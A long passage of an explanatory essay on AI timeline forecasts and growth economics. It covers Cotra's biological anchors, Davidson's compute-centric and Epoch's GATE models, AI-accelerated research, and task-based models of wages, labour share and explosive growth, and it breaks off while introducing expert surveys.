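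*GATE* (2025), an economic model discussed below, prices Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip, at about $30,000 for 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At that rate, $1,000 buys about a third of the computing power Moravec estimated for the brain, and if prices halve every two and a half years, it will buy all of it before 2030. An operation on an AI chip isn't quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions, but the result is still impressive for a forecast made more than 25 years ago.

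He was less accurate about what the hardware would do. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), he predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. In 1993 he also expected general-purpose robots to spread through factories and offices between 2000 and 2010, and eventually to clean houses and cook. Robots that reasoned and understood language would follow in the 2030s. Ordinary computers reached on time the power he had specified for the first robots, but the robots didn't appear, and language and reasoning came first, in chatbots.

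Moravec based his case on the observation that AI tends to improve as researchers get faster computers. In an exchange about the article (Hanson and Moravec 1998), Robin Hanson asked whose computers mattered. If it was the typical researcher's, he argued, the field could speed up greatly by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. AI companies have since done something like giving supercomputers to a few people. A supercomputer is worth dedicating to training because a company can train a program once and copy it as often as it likes. Moravec had noticed that advantage, but his date depended on the cost of running one brain.

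### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, asked instead how much computing it would take to train a machine. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, is about transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such AI could arrive before machines can do every job. Cotra used several comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and gave each a weight. The table is based on a summary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

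| Anchor | What it assumes training must match | Operations needed (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's processing from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized model, feedback within minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | A brain-sized model, feedback within days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
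| Neural network, long horizon | A brain-sized model, feedback after up to decades | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Evolution | All the processing by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None of these | More than the anchors suggest | no figure | 10% |

The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a human brain does by age 32. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a common estimate, that comes to about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Cotra's median is 10,000 times higher, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. A much lower figure would also have implied that some AI systems of the time were already transformative, which they clearly weren't.

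The three neural-network anchors differ in their horizon, which is how long a model has to work before anyone can tell whether it did well. People can judge a guess at the next word in a sentence within a second or so, but may need years to judge how well a model runs a company. The horizon is at most 17 minutes for the short anchor, 12 days for the medium one and 32 years for the long one. Each thousandfold increase in the horizon raises the training computation about 300-fold. Cotra considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty in the report.

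To find out when somebody could afford these amounts, Cotra made three assumptions:

- Better algorithms halve the computation required every two to three years.
- The price of computing halves about every two and a half years, until it has fallen a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest country.

Together, these trends make the largest training run about 2.5 times more effective each year, or about ten times more effective every two and a half years. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is roughly the probability that training it requires no more computation than somebody could afford by then. Cotra's model gave a chance of 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, and she rounded the median to 2050.

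Many critics objected to the stranger anchors, such as the one that treats the average animal in evolutionary history as a nematode worm. But *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. Keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days would barely have changed the forecast date.

The assumption about algorithmic progress caused a much larger error. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on it than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, where the computation needed for a fixed level of performance had halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers improve fastest on narrow tasks they can measure. According to the retrospective, the efficiency of frontier AI rose by about 200% a year, whereas she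 had assumed about 30%.

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. In 2025 John Crox put newer measurements into a later model of the same kind and got a date of about 2030. But Crox also cut the computation required from 10<sup>36</sup> operations to about 10<sup>32</sup>. Effective compute has recently grown about 10.7-fold a year, and at that rate the cut alone makes the date almost four years earlier.

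Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, objected that people would probably find a new approach to AI that made the report's calculations irrelevant. No such approach has appeared, though Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the report useful for setting limits on the date. The anchors span 13 powers of ten, so they can rule out very little, but that is still better than having no limits.

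### From effective compute to tasks and output

In Cotra's model, a training run either produces transformative AI or it doesn't. Tom Davidson's compute-centric model, which he published in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, adds the stages in between. It starts with effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms:

effective compute = algorithmic efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

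If a new algorithm reaches the same performance with half the operations, effective compute doubles on the same hardware. This measure makes it easy to add together progress in hardware and in algorithms. It also assumes that *some* amount of computing would have been enough with the algorithms of 2020. If a method lets machines do something the old algorithms could never have learned, effective compute can't measure its value.

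Davidson then links effective compute to the share of mental tasks that AI could readily take over. His best guess is that 10<sup>32</sup> operations, measured with 2020 algorithms, would be enough for 20% of these tasks and 10<sup>36</sup> for all. The evidence for the size of this gap is thin. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest about two powers of ten, while the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggests about five. Davidson chose four and considered anything from one to eight plausible.

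The next step is to estimate how much automation raises output. If AI does a share x of the tasks, people can move to the rest, so output rises to at least 1 ÷ (1 − x) times its old level. With unlimited AI on the automated tasks, Davidson's best guess is that output could reach 1 ÷ (1 − x)³ times its old level. Automating half of all tasks would therefore multiply output by between two and eight. The tasks that machines still can't do, called weak links, would keep it from rising further.

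In Davidson's model, AI also takes over part of the research that improves AI. Davidson estimates that algorithms' efficiency has doubled about 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative spending on algorithm research, and that hardware has doubled about five times for each doubling of its research spending. Extra researchers, human or not, therefore make a large difference. In his main scenario, automation goes from 20% to 100% of mental tasks in about five years with their help and about 12 without it. The model's median date for automating all mental tasks is 2043, ten years before Cotra's, and Davidson attributes about six of those ten years to AI's help before it can do every task.

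*GATE*, which Epoch AI built, uses a similar chain but lets an imaginary planner decide how much the world invests. It starts with 10% of tasks automated and a largest training run of 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Under the default settings, the automated share stays at 10% until effective compute reaches about 10<sup>30.6</sup>. Each further tenfold increase then adds about 15 percentage points, up to 100% at 10<sup>36.5</sup>. Running a model for longer can partly replace training, and a hundredfold increase in running time has about the same effect as a tenfold increase in training.

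The model next divides the computing left for running AI by the amount needed to replace one worker, which gives the number of "digital workers". Replacing a worker takes 10<sup>15</sup> operations a year on the easiest tasks and 10<sup>24</sup> on the hardest. The digital workers join the human ones, output rises, and the planner spends part of the increase on chips and research. In GATE, AI speeds up its own development mostly by making the world richer, whereas in Davidson's model it does so mainly by doing research.

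The planner's choices are hard to believe. Epoch AI reports that the optimal AI investment for 2025 in its simulations was $25 trillion, fifty times commitments such as OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project. The podcast *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* singles out a default scenario in which the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. A planner who knows that automation will pay off invests far more than real companies, which have to find lenders and might be wrong.

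GATE takes its default requirement of 10<sup>36.5</sup> operations from Cotra, and Davidson used the same range of requirements as Cotra did. The three models therefore share one very uncertain guess about how much computing is enough, and their agreement is not independent confirmation of it. They differ in their projections of how fast the world will get there.

### How long would ten powers of ten take?

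GATE's starting point is 10.8 powers of ten short of its requirement, so a gap of ten is a reasonable example. A factor of ten counts as 1 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of three as 0.48 and a factor of six as 0.78. The time needed is

years = 10 ÷ (log of spending growth + log of hardware growth + log of algorithm growth)

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and had reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion, while OpenAI's was growing threefold. The projection assumes that spending on the largest training run grows as fast as Anthropic's total, and that operations per dollar double every two and a half years, or grow by a factor of 1.32 a year. The table shows the result for three rates of algorithmic progress.

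| Algorithmic efficiency grows each year by | Years if spending keeps growing fourfold | Years if Anthropic's spending stops at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.32 times (close to Cotra's assumption) | 12 | 36 |
| 3 times | 8.3 | 14 |
| 6 times | 6.7 | 9.6 |

The spending in the middle column is impossible, because even in the fastest case Anthropic would end up spending about $400 trillion a year, nearly four times world output. The last column caps spending at about 1% of world output, close to the limit that Davidson sets on the largest training run. Spending then provides only 1.4 of the ten orders of magnitude, so better algorithms and cheaper chips have to provide the other 8.6.

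Algorithmic efficiency might have a limit too. GATE's table of default settings caps it at 10,000 times its 2025 level, though its text gives 100,000. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, it would reach the lower limit in about five years. Cheaper hardware would then have to supply the last 4.6 powers of ten, and the whole process would take 38 years instead of 9.6. This roughly fourfold difference depends on an estimate of the limit that GATE calls highly speculative.

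Recent evidence supports fast algorithmic progress but doesn't settle the rate. The studies GATE cites imply gains of 1.7 to 2.5 times a year, the retrospective on Cotra uses three times, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates about six times.

Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) strengthens the case that algorithms matter most. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. That limit is at most twice GATE's figure for the largest run at the start of 2025. At the 3.6-fold annual growth rate in the retrospective, computing would have increased thirteenfold in two years.

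Total progress may still have been about as fast as the retrospective implies. Doubling the computing and improving efficiency sixfold a year for two years makes effective compute 72 times larger, compared with 114 times at 10.7-fold a year. But the source of the growth matters for a forecast, because nobody can schedule better algorithms years ahead as a company can plan a data centre.

These figures also roughly place the best models on Cotra's scale. If efficiency has improved threefold a year since 2020, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is now equivalent to about 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> with 2020 algorithms. If it has improved sixfold a year, the figure is about 5 × 10<sup>30</sup>. Either would put the best models past the lifetime anchor, yet AI hasn't changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This counts against that anchor, which is the lowest and which Cotra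 never took very seriously. The next anchor, at 10<sup>32</sup>, requires between 20 and 1,400 times as many operations as these models used, measured with 2020 algorithms.

### How much does AI speed up AI research?

Davidson expected automation to speed up AI research modestly at first. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he estimated that automating 20% of the mental tasks in AI research would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, and automating 40% would make it about 1.8 times as fast.

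Two companies published evidence on this in late 2026 that appears to conflict. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

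The two reports measure different things. OpenAI's 46% covers only tasks that its researchers hand over, presumably ones they think an agent might manage, so it represents a smaller share of all research. Google's figure covers code changes in general. If we treat the other 12% of those changes as fully automated, Davidson's minimum formula gives 1 ÷ 0.88, which means progress would be only 1.14 times as fast. The same formula would give 1.85 times for OpenAI's 46%.

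In the example with threefold algorithmic progress and limited spending, the smaller speed-up would cut the 14 years to about 13, and the larger one to under nine. Both calculations assume the threefold rate doesn't already include AI's help. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ by a factor of two or more, so a speed-up of 1.14 would be very hard to detect. DeepMind's finding therefore rules out a large effect at the time, but not a small, growing one.

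AI's contribution to building its successors may already have grown. The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026) that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called this contribution a major factor in recent gains. His statement came from an interview rather than a measurement, but he made it only about a month after the more cautious report.

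Faster coding may also leave researchers waiting for computers to run their experiments. If an AI doubles the number of good ideas but the lab can test only as many as before, progress will not double. Davidson's model includes this bottleneck, and Kaplan still describes computing as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### The work that needs a body

Davidson's 100% automation refers to mental tasks, including the mental part of physical jobs, such as a plumber interpreting what a leak looks like, but not the manual work. His model also reserves some tasks for machinery and equipment. His "wild guess" is that unlimited AI doing every mental task, with no additional equipment, would raise world output only about sixfold.

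GATE does not distinguish between manual and mental tasks. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model lets software alone replace people at every task, when in practice it would probably need equipment such as robots. A planner in GATE can therefore automate nursing by training a larger AI model, without building machines that can lift patients.

Physical work could lag far behind. Moravec noted in 1993 that the AI programs of the early 1970s reasoned about as well as college freshmen, while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He suggested that evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years improving sight and movement, so people find them easy and underestimate how hard they are. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people are not especially good at it. Machines have since acquired these abilities in an order that fits his explanation.

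Davidson's list of tasks that suit AI supports the same conclusion. AI does best where training data is plentiful, answers are easy to check, mistakes do little harm and skills learned in simulation don't have to transfer to the real world. Writing software meets most of these conditions, while turning a frail patient in bed meets almost none. Better AI could design robots and write their control programs, but somebody would still have to build the robots and test them in hospitals and on building sites, which takes longer than testing a program.

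Complete automation also requires robots to cost no more than people. To use invented numbers, a robot that costs $60,000 and works 4,000 hours a year for three years costs $5 an hour before electricity and repairs. Epoch AI puts the world's total pay at about $50 trillion a year, and GATE puts the labour force at 3.6 billion, so the average worker earns about $14,000 a year, or $7 an hour for 2,000 hours. The robot would cost less than the average worker but more than somebody who earns $2 an hour. Cheaper chips would do little to change that if most of the $60,000 went on motors, joints and batteries.

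## What do growth models predict as machines take over every task?

If robots lag behind software, machines may do most of the world's work for years before they can do all of it. In growth models, as long as output depends on some task that still needs people, that task limits how fast the economy can grow. Once no such task is left, growth speeds up dramatically and the labour share falls towards zero, though wages could rise or fall. Economists who expect slow growth and those who expect explosive growth often use the same kind of model, and mostly disagree about how long the last tasks will take to automate.

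### Building the task model

A task model treats output as the product of many tasks, with either people or machines doing each one. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, build one from a few assumptions:

- A worker can do any task equally well.
- Machines can do some of the tasks, and at these one machine replaces one worker.
- Firms spread their machines evenly over the tasks that machines do, and their workers evenly over the rest.
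- Output depends on all the tasks together, and extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another.

The elasticity of substitution measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. At zero, tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless without right ones. At one or more, enough work on some tasks could raise output without limit even if the others stayed the same. Aghion and colleagues assume the elasticity is below one, which makes every task essential.

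At an elasticity of 0.5 the model reduces to a short formula:

output = 1 ÷ (a<sup>2</sup>/K + (1 − a)<sup>2</sup>/L)

where a is the share of tasks that machines do, K the number of machines and L the number of workers.

Suppose 100 workers do all the tasks, so output is 100. Machines so plentiful that they cost nothing then take over half the tasks. The first term disappears, and output rises to 100 ÷ 0.5<sup>2</sup>, or 400.

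At this elasticity, output behaves like the average speed of a car on a road where each stretch is a task. If the car could cross half the road instantly, its average speed would double, and no further improvement to that half would help. Output doubles again because all the workers can move to the remaining half of the tasks, putting twice as many people on each.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, derive the general rule. If a fraction f of tasks still needs people and machines do the rest for nothing, output rises by a factor of

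(1/f)<sup>1/(1 − elasticity)</sup>

| Tasks that still need people | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.5, but workers stay where they are | Elasticity 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 100 times | 10 times | 27 times |
| 1% | 10,000 times | 100 times | 720 times |

Automating the first half of all tasks raises output fourfold in the first column. Going from 90% to 99% raises it another hundredfold, even though it adds only 9% of tasks. The last tasks matter so much because they are all that still holds output back. (Davidson's best guess in the compute-centric model, which used a cube, corresponds to an elasticity of two-thirds.)

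The assumption that machines are free and unlimited is extreme. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI added only nine times as much work as people now do on each task, output could rise at most tenfold, even with complete automation.

Weak links also explain why people can keep earning most of the income while machines do most of the tasks. With 100 workers, 1,000 machines and half the tasks automated, the formula gives an output of 364, and only 9% of it goes to the machines' owners. The machines' work has become so cheap that people spend little on it. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who observed that industries with slow productivity growth take up a rising share of spending.

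Automation, by contrast, pushes up capital's share of income, because machines earn more when they do more tasks. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. Output growth settles at 2% a year and capital's share at about a third, even as the share of automated tasks approaches 100%. A century of constant growth and a stable labour share is therefore compatible with extensive automation.

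### When no task is left

If machines can do everything, output depends only on how many machines there are and how good they are. Suppose machines worth $100 produce $50 of output a year, their owners reinvest 30% of that output, and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The stock then grows by $10 a year ($15 − $5), or 10%, and output grows with it. If better technology lets the same machines produce $100 a year, growth rises to 25%. As long as technology improves, growth keeps rising, but it stays finite.

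Automating research as well makes the feedback stronger, because more machines produce more ideas, which lead to more machines. In the version by Aghion and colleagues, output then becomes infinite at a finite date. If the elasticity is below one, this happens only if machines do every research task. If it is exactly one, automating just half the tasks in research and production could be enough, provided that new ideas raise output strongly.

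Only tasks that growth depends on can hold it back. Restrepo calls these bottleneck work, which presumably includes building power stations. People could go on doing supplementary work, such as live theatre, for centuries without slowing growth.

### How long could weak links delay an explosion?

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Stanford growth economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti tried to estimate this from American history. They needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. No such record exists, so they asked ChatGPT's research tool to list essential tasks and estimate how far each was automated in different years, a step they call heroic. The tool estimated that the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

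They conclude that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Automation helps mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. If automation had stopped in 1950, private business would have lost at least 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity.

That figure is sensitive to the model's assumptions. With an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, it drops to 57%. If automation went only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' advantage could be as small as 0.1 points a year. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, put automation's contribution to past growth at around half.

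Jones and Tonetti then ran the model forward, with machines gradually taking over both production and research. They assumed that people get 0.5% better at their tasks each year, and they compared two futures:

- If machines keep improving as they have across private business, growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be without any acceleration.
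- If all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, which gained 9.5 points a year on people, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential task always needs people.

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gave newer figures in May, with growth in the faster case reaching 13% by 2040.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on the strength of the feedback from automation to ideas and back. Jones and Tonetti approximate it as

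feedback = (0.5% + automation rate ÷ (1 − elasticity)) ÷ 3%

The automation rate is the percentage of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Total output initially grows at 3%. An automation rate of 1.7% in the first case gives feedback of about 1, and a rate of 4% in the second gives feedback of about 2. Feedback above 1 leads to explosive growth.

The slow case is therefore only just short of explosive. Its feedback is more precisely 0.95, at which growth per person would eventually settle at 19% a year, though only after a very long time. Raising the elasticity to 0.5 and changing nothing else increases the feedback to 1.3, and the "business as usual" economy explodes too.

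Economists don't know the elasticity between tasks well enough to rule that out. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87, but these measure how easily firms replace labour with capital. As Jones and Tonetti point out, that substitution includes switching whole tasks from people to machines, so the elasticity between tasks is probably lower.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) criticised an earlier draft, in which output was only 4% higher by 2040. Coey doubts that four decades or more of data can reflect what AI has learned to do in the last few years. The model also has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task, so AI cannot speed up its own development in particular. Coey suggests adding "digital workers" as a third kind of input, and expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks, where success would be most profitable.

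The point about AI's own development is the most damaging because the model cannot represent it. Digital workers would make less difference than they seem to, since machines in the model can already replace people one for one, and the outcome depends on whether they can do the remaining tasks. Bottlenecks have always been the most profitable tasks to automate, so the historical data already include whatever progress companies made in automating them. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

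A blogger who heard Jones speak disagrees with him mainly about robots. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts that robots will be able to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and that growth will be at least 30% a year by 2040. Jones and Tonetti expect that people will still be needed for several decades for some tasks, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring a renovated building. Bayesian Investor answers that machines will do whichever of those tasks growth requires, and that the remaining weak links will then be things like energy.

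This is a fair reading of the model, in which weak links keep human work important only while people are needed for them. But the argument for 2030 extrapolates from AI's rapid progress on mental tasks to physical tasks, where progress has been slower so far.

The last tasks could also be automated slowly because AI needs data to learn them, a factor that Jones and Tonetti leave out. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) assumes that people and machines produce this data by doing the task. Without new investment in machines, the share of work left to people shrinks by a power law. To use invented numbers, it might fall to 10% after ten years but reach 1% only after a hundred. If the stock of machines can grow, however, the same model produces an explosion at a finite date.

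### The case for even odds

Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance that AI will automate work widely and that explosive growth of at least 30% a year will follow by 2100. Because this is the chance of both happening, they must think explosive growth is more likely than not if automation is widespread.

They give three reasons to expect it. The first is that more machines would produce more ideas, and more ideas would lead to more machines, as in the model of automated research. On the best available estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find, growth would explode as long as doubling both the equipment and the machines that replace workers raised output by more than about 60%. Today, doubling labour and capital together roughly doubles output.

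In their second argument, growth comes from adding cheap digital workers, without any new ideas. They estimate that enough computing to match a brain costs about $15,000 per worker. At that price, an economy that saves 20% of its income could add workers fast enough to grow by 30% a year. But they assume that a brain does 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. At 10<sup>16</sup>, which is also plausible, the economy would have to save everything it produced to grow that fast. Cheaper chips would solve that problem within a decade or so.

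The $15,000 also leaves out the cost of the robot's body. Erdil and Besiroglu mention industrial robots that cost about $100,000. Adding that to their formula raises the required saving rate to 83%, which no country could manage. If each robot worked around the clock and replaced four people, the rate would drop to about 32%, which is high but below what some East Asian economies have saved. The argument is therefore much stronger for office work than for physical work.

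The third argument rests on the jump in output that the weak-links formula predicts. A hundredfold rise means annual growth of about 30% if it takes 17 or 18 years, but less than 10% if it takes fifty.

Erdil and Besiroglu then try to refute themselves. They take these objections most seriously:

- Governments could restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu expect the incentives to cheat to be too strong, and compare the problem to limiting nuclear weapons. From the 1780s England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out and the country gave up in the 1840s.
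- Land, energy or some other fixed resource could run short. The historical record suggests about a 40% chance of some new bottleneck before growth speeds up tenfold. They lower this because there is room for about a hundredfold increase in built-up land and a thousandfold increase in energy use.
- Physical work could take so long to automate that the gains arrive gradually. They consider 30 to 40 years the slowest plausible transition, and note that even a steady pace of automation would concentrate the growth near the end.
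- AI could remain too unreliable to work without supervision. If people had to keep a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity were a third, output would rise only eightfold, and growth would average 30% only if that happened within eight years.

Erdil and Besiroglu judge each of these obstacles unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but the chance that at least one does is higher. If five independent obstacles each had a 15% chance of preventing it, the chance of avoiding all five would be only 44%. They warn against multiplying the chances like this, because several of the obstacles depend on the same elasticity and would tend to occur together.

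They perhaps give too little weight to resource limits. Trammell and Korinek show that even a modest role for land turns the explosion into fast but steady growth. If land and other natural resources earn 5% of income, roughly the most they earn today, growth settles at 20 times the rate of technological progress. Progress of 1% a year would then produce growth of 20% a year, which is extraordinary but below the 30% threshold.

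### Would we see an explosion coming?

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity. If computers were becoming good substitutes for everything else, people should spend a growing share of their money on them as they get cheaper. Capital's share of income should also rise, and productivity should grow faster and faster. He found most of these signs missing and concluded that a singularity was not near.

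More recent figures are still mixed. Capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, according to Jones and Tonetti, which is the kind of change Nordhaus's test is meant to detect. But Jones's slides show that information technology's share of American income has been only about 3% to 4.5% since the 1980s, despite enormous improvements in the technology. Income per person has continued to grow at about 2% a year.

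These tests are better at detecting an explosion that has begun than at ruling one out. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, an economy that will explode and one that will stagnate look the same for 75 years. They differ in whether machines can do the last few tasks, which no current statistic measures. Jones expects growth to accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

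In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over the next ten years, or about 1% in total. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his inputs and got 0.7 points a year, or about 7% in total. Both estimates concern only the tasks that AI was likely to take over soon. Neither conflicts with forecasts of explosive growth once machines can do everything, though people sometimes cite Acemoglu's as evidence against such forecasts.

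### Would people still earn wages?

Partial automation often helps workers. Jones notes that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, yet there are now more radiologists and they earn more. Reading scans is only part of their job, so a machine that does it makes the rest of their time more valuable. Drivers are in a worse position, because a self-driving car does nearly everything they do.

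The formula from the start of this section shows the same pattern for a whole economy. The table keeps the number of workers at 100, the number of machines at 1,000 and the elasticity at 0.5, and changes only the share of tasks that machines can do.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 364 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 719 | 4.7 | 65% |
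| 90% | 1,099 | 1.2 | 11% |
| All | 1,100 | 1.0 | 9% |

Wages rise almost fivefold and then fall back to where they started, while output never falls. Wages fall because workers crowd into fewer tasks, and at 90% automation they all share the last tenth. With 10,000 machines instead of 1,000, the wage at that point would be higher, at about 30. Once machines can do every task, extra machines no longer raise the wage, because a worker is then worth as much as one machine.

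In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe wages as depending on a race between automation and investment. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. If there is no limit to complexity and enough tasks are very complex, people always have work and wages can rise forever. If human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages could also fall earlier if automation outpaced investment. The risk of an early fall is greater in the scenario where machines match people within five years than in the twenty-year scenario.

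Trammell and Korinek are less sure of a collapse, because machines may never be exact substitutes for people. They compare robots to immigrants. If the newcomers have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages don't change, but if their skills differ, both groups can gain from trade. Wages could still fall if owners move buildings and equipment away from human workers to build more robots, or if a growing number of robots compete with people for land.

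In Restrepo's model, a wage settles at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work. If replacing an accountant takes computing that could otherwise produce $30,000 of output a year, nobody will pay the accountant more than that. The wage could be comfortable or very low, depending on how much computing the job requires.

The labour share is much less likely to survive. Restrepo's lower estimate of a brain's capacity is 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, so the 3.6 billion workers in GATE are together equivalent to 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second. Once the world's computers had a hundred times that capacity, workers would earn about 1% of all income. This would require computing capacity to grow almost four-million-fold from his estimate of today's level.

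Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, show that total pay can shrink because there are fewer jobs, even while people who still have jobs earn as much as before or more. Rising pay among employed nurses would therefore not prove that human work as a whole was keeping its value.

### What would make the labour share fall to zero?

Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, Automation, and the Long-Run Share of Labor*, work out conditions under which it must. Their model has many industries, and workers can retrain and move between them. The labour share still goes to zero if all of these hold:

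- People can own any number of machines, but each person has only one body to work with. This would matter less if workers could keep adding to their skills without limit in the same occupation.
- Machines are technically able to do every task in every industry. One permanent exception might be enough to save the labour share.
- Robots can profitably build more robots without human help once other machinery is cheap enough. If making robots always required people, wages would keep robots expensive.
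- As people get richer, they don't keep shifting their spending towards things that humans make.
- Some households are patient enough to keep saving, so that the stock of machines continues to grow.

In this model, saving gives firms a reason to automate another industry without any improvement in technology, because it makes machines cheaper relative to wages. This holds even where labour and capital are poor substitutes within each industry. The process takes a long time, since at any date some industries may still rely on people, and wages can rise without limit along the way.

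The condition about spending looks the easiest to doubt. Some things, such as a concert by human musicians, need people by definition. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Philip Trammell uses a simple example to show that even a mild taste for them could be enough. A consumer gets satisfaction of

10 × (1 − e<sup>−K</sup>) + (1 − e<sup>−L</sup>)

from K units of machine-made goods and L units of human services. Machine-made goods can provide ten times as much satisfaction as human ones, but each extra unit adds less. Keep L at 1. When K is 2, prices in a competitive market give labour 12% of spending. When K is 5, labour gets 52%, and when K is 10 it gets 99%. By then the consumer has almost everything that machines can offer, and would rather have a little more live music.

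Machines might build other machines without human help while people kept performing for one another. The number of machines could then grow explosively while most consumer spending went to wages. Most growth models miss this possibility, according to Trammell, because they treat machines and consumer goods as a single kind of output.

Trammell nevertheless expects the labour share to fall, mainly because machines would keep inventing new things for people to want. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would one day have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people invented new things to spend it on, such as cars and telephones. Similarly, Coca-Cola's original drink fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth now because competitors kept inventing other drinks, even though plenty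 of people still like it.

Human services also take time to enjoy. A person who could spend the evening on far better machine-made entertainment might not go to a concert even if it were free. Land, beaches and historical artefacts are scarce too, and their owners would compete with workers for the same spending. Rich people who already have everything they want might keep investing, either to fund good causes or to stay ahead of other rich people.

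These arguments are about the tastes of people much richer than anyone alive, so there is little evidence to test them. Recent American history supports Trammell's conclusion. Richer households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive things, yet the labour share has fallen as the country has grown richer. Wages in arts, entertainment and recreation are less than 0.6% of American GDP, so human performance would have to grow enormously to replace the income people earn from other work. Chess is a better precedent for the other side. Computers have beaten the best players for decades, and people still spend more to watch humans play.

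## What dates do experts give, and why do they differ so widely?

Growth models mostly leave open when machines will be able to do everything, so people who want a date often ask experts. Their answers range from next year to the next century. Much of that spread comes from how the question is worded and who answers it. Experts also disagree about how much very capable AI would change the economy, and surveys suggest that economists disagree more about this than about how fast AI will improve.

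### Two questions with answers 69 years apart

Grace and colleagues surveyed their 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results two years later. They asked about complete automation in two ways:

- High-level machine intelligence arrives when machines working without human help can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers".
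- Full automation of labour arrives when every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply" than people.

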